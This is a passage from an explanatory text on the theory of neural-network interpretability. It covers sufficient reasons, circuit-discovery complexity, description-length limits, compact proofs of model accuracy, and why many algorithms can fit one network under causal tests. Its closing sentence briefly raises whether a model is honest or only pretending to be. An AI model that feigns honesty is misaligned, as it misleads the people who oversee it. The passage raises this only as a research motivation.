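
### A global answer can be easier to find

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended this work to explanations that hold on all inputs. A global sufficient reason is a set S for which

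f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every x and every z

They proved that each function has exactly one minimal set of this kind, where minimal means that no entry can be dropped. But a single input can have very many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and outputs 1 when at least 10 are on. If all 20 are on, any 10 of them are a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756.

Surprisingly, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for one input but only coNP-complete for all inputs. To find the set for all inputs, a program can start with every entry and try to drop them one at a time. It reaches the same set in any order, so it needs only one check per entry, although each check is a hard problem. For one input, different orders can lead to different sets, and the program may have to compare a huge number of them. Perceptrons show the opposite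 pattern, since the problem is in P for one input and coNP-complete for all inputs.

The result does not mean that whole networks are easier to explain than single answers. The minimal global set for the toy network is {x1, x2}, which is also the set for the functions "both are on" and "at least one is on". As an explanation, the set is true, complete and short, but it does not distinguish the toy network's function from the other two. For a language model, the corresponding explanation would probably be that every part of the prompt can matter.

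### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the parts inside the network. Their basic question is whether a network M has a circuit C with at most k units that gives the right answer:

- on one input: is there a C such that C(x) = M(x)?
- on all inputs: is there a C such that C(x) = M(x) for every x?

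The question about one input is NP-complete, and the question about all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. So for circuits, unlike sets of entries, the global question is harder. Even finding a circuit close to the smallest size is hard in general.

Some weaker goals are easy. A program can remove units in a fixed order until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the original answer and has at least one unit it needs, though it may also contain many useless ones. A program can also find neurons that respond to every input on one list and to none on another by running the network on both lists. Researchers do something similar when they label neurons from examples. This method is quick because it checks only a finite set of inputs, but it therefore gives no guarantee about other inputs.

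### Trained networks may be easier

All these theorems are about the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P differs from NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may be very different from trained ones. Engineers regularly solve large NP-complete scheduling problems because the cases they meet have structure that makes them easier to solve.

Barceló and colleagues accept this limit and suggest looking for features that make a particular network hard or easy. They give the example of a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, where the task is to choose at most k points so that every link touches a chosen point. This problem is NP-complete, but a known method solves it in about 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the graph. With k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, that is about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Circuit discovery might be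 similarly manageable if the circuits in trained networks are small.

Researchers have found useful circuits, such as the 200 neurons for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not prove that no smaller circuit would work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one attempt to combine automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A theorem about the worst case leaves open whether trained networks are easy or hard to explain.

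### A table of random facts

There is a simple proof that some functions have no short description. This limit on length is separate from the difficulty of finding an explanation.

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to N yes-or-no questions, and someone chose each answer by tossing a coin. There are 2ᴺ possible tables of answers. Each description, written in bits, can stand for only one table, and there are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ descriptions shorter than N − c bits. The share of tables with such a description is therefore less than

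2ᴺ⁻ᶜ / 2ᴺ = 1 / 2ᶜ

Fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. For a million questions, a complete explanation of nearly every such network would need about a million bits, or roughly 125,000 characters of plain text.

Allowing some mistakes helps less than one might hope. To get a share p of a large random table right, a description needs at least about

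N · (1 − H(p)) bits, where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

For a million questions, 99% accuracy takes about 919,000 bits and 90% takes about 531,000. The length falls to zero only at 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

The sentence "it looks up each answer in a stored table" is still a good short explanation of how the network works, although it leaves out the answers. Some facts about the world also follow from others, unlike the results of coin tosses. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas can answer the Dallas question without storing a third fact. A language model's knowledge is therefore a mixture of patterns and arbitrary details, and the counting argument does not show how much of each there is.

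Proving that a particular network has no short description is much harder than proving that most tables have none. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any fixed set of consistent axioms has a limit L, such that the axioms cannot be used to prove, for any specific object, that its shortest description is longer than L. The limit depends on the axioms and is tiny compared with a large language model. In Chaitin's theorem, a description is any program that eventually produces the object, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Under that definition, it is impossible to prove that a large language model has no short description. If an explanation also has to be usable in a reasonable time, a proof could exist in principle, but checking all the shorter candidates would be infeasible.

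### Is the training recipe the best explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that trained networks probably resemble the table of facts more than people would like. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the network has millions of weights. They suggest that the most compact account may be the architecture, the learning rule, the goal of training and the data, and nobody can compress the data very far.

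Lillicrap and Kording's main example compares two games. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position in Go, although people have long tried to write such rules down. Each additional rule helps a little, and any short list leaves out a lot. Lillicrap and Kording think everyday knowledge is like Go. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle.

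Lillicrap and Kording also point out that, when they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were not readable. But failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists, both for these networks and for Go. Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture. They accept that people may one day understand such a network, and suggest looking for a proof that this is impossible.

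The recipe is also a poor explanation of the trained network. Anyone with the code, the data and the random starting point could in principle rebuild it exactly. But like the bare formula for every unit, the recipe fails on usability, because predicting the network's response to a new prompt would still require training the network and running it.

There is some evidence that training itself can shorten the description. In "grokking", a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to do well on new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. Measures of the network's complexity usually fall when the change happens, as if the network had replaced a list of answers with a rule. This is encouraging for tasks that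 have a rule, but it doesn't help when there is no rule to learn.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much an explanation shortens something. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP neurons, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers then tried to prove statements of the form

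share of all inputs on which the model is right ≥ b

A good proof has a high b and takes few operations. Running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs requires no understanding of it and gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The explanation of these models is short. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45. The more of this explanation a proof used, the fewer calculations it needed:

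| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column shows an estimate of how many numbers a person would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points of accuracy. After that, making the proof slightly shorter loses a lot of accuracy.

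The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose a score is f + g, and both parts depend on a number y that is either 0 or 1. If y = 0, then f = 0 and g = 10. If y = 1, then f = 10 and g = 0. The score is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it allows y to be 0 for f and 1 for g. Gross and colleagues combined such parts in a better way, without which the guarantee in the third row drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

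Small errors with no known pattern cause the most trouble. If there are 10,000 errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a sum of 100. Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they simplified each of the weight matrices behind the attention calculation. The calculation as a whole is very simple, with one component about 620 times as large as the next. But the worst-case error from simplifying the matrices one by one was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

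If they are right, a short explanation may be true even though every proof of it is long. Their experiment doesn't establish a minimum length for explanations or proofs. They tried 102 kinds of proof, and a cleverer one might be shorter. A proof of accuracy is also different from an explanation, since checking every input proves a model's exact accuracy without explaining how the model works. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would help with ordinary errors but could miss a rare failure.

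### Many algorithms can fit one network

A complete explanation might also not be unique. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers replace some of its activations with those from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with years, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

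Two different accounts of the toy network can both score 100% if the test checks only whether the output is above 0.5. One is that h1 counts the inputs that are on, and the other is that h1 only records whether any input is on. Swapping activations can set h1 to 0, 1 or 2 and h2 to 0 or 1. Both accounts correctly predict that the output is above 0.5 only if h1 is 1 or 2 and h2 is 0. Checking the exact output would distinguish them, because h1 = 2 with h2 = 0 gives an output of 2.

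Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit the same network. They then prove a much stronger result about tests in which researchers first transform the activations. For any algorithm A and any network N that meet five conditions, there are reversible maps, one for each layer, under which every swap in N gives the output that A predicts. The conditions are:

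- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because each layer contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can extract it, compute A's output, and set activations that make the network produce that output. The toy network doesn't meet the second condition. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no map could recover which input was on.

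The theorem shows only that suitable maps exist, not that researchers could learn them from limited data or that the learned maps would work on new inputs. In one experiment, an algorithm that starts by copying part of the input scored only about 50% with every kind of map the researchers tried.

Other experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters could not do this task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained models of every size, even on examples that were not used to train the maps. A perfect score was therefore no evidence that a model used the algorithm, or even that it could do the task.

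### Which mappings should count?

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can rotate the activations but cannot compute much of the algorithm itself. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the score for the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training.

However, choosing linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The strictest choice is to match each step of the algorithm with its own set of neurons, without any transformation. This choice usually scored worst on their other task, which used a very small network. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in language models have one main function, this restriction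 is easier to justify in MLP layers. It would make little sense in the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special role.

Causal tests alone can't settle the matter, because these experiments already used them. The tests are more informative if researchers fix the map in advance and use it to predict something new, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that their model would close very long lists incorrectly.

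### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as an estimate that could be wrong. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper compares this result with those of several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (discussed earlier), which produce plausible explanations for random networks. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain the result is.

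How strongly a passed test supports an explanation depends on how often incorrect explanations also pass. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being correct before the test, and correct explanations pass 95% of the time. If incorrect explanations pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is correct to 95%. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 54%. With the flexible maps on random language models, incorrect explanations passed 100% of the time, so a pass was no evidence that an explanation was correct.

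If two explanations make the same prediction in every possible test, no amount of data can help us choose between them. Similarly, in the theorem by Locatello and colleagues, more pictures would not reveal the "real" axes of an image generator. Someone who only wants to edit a model can use either explanation, but that would not answer Gao's question of whether a model is honest or only pretending to be.
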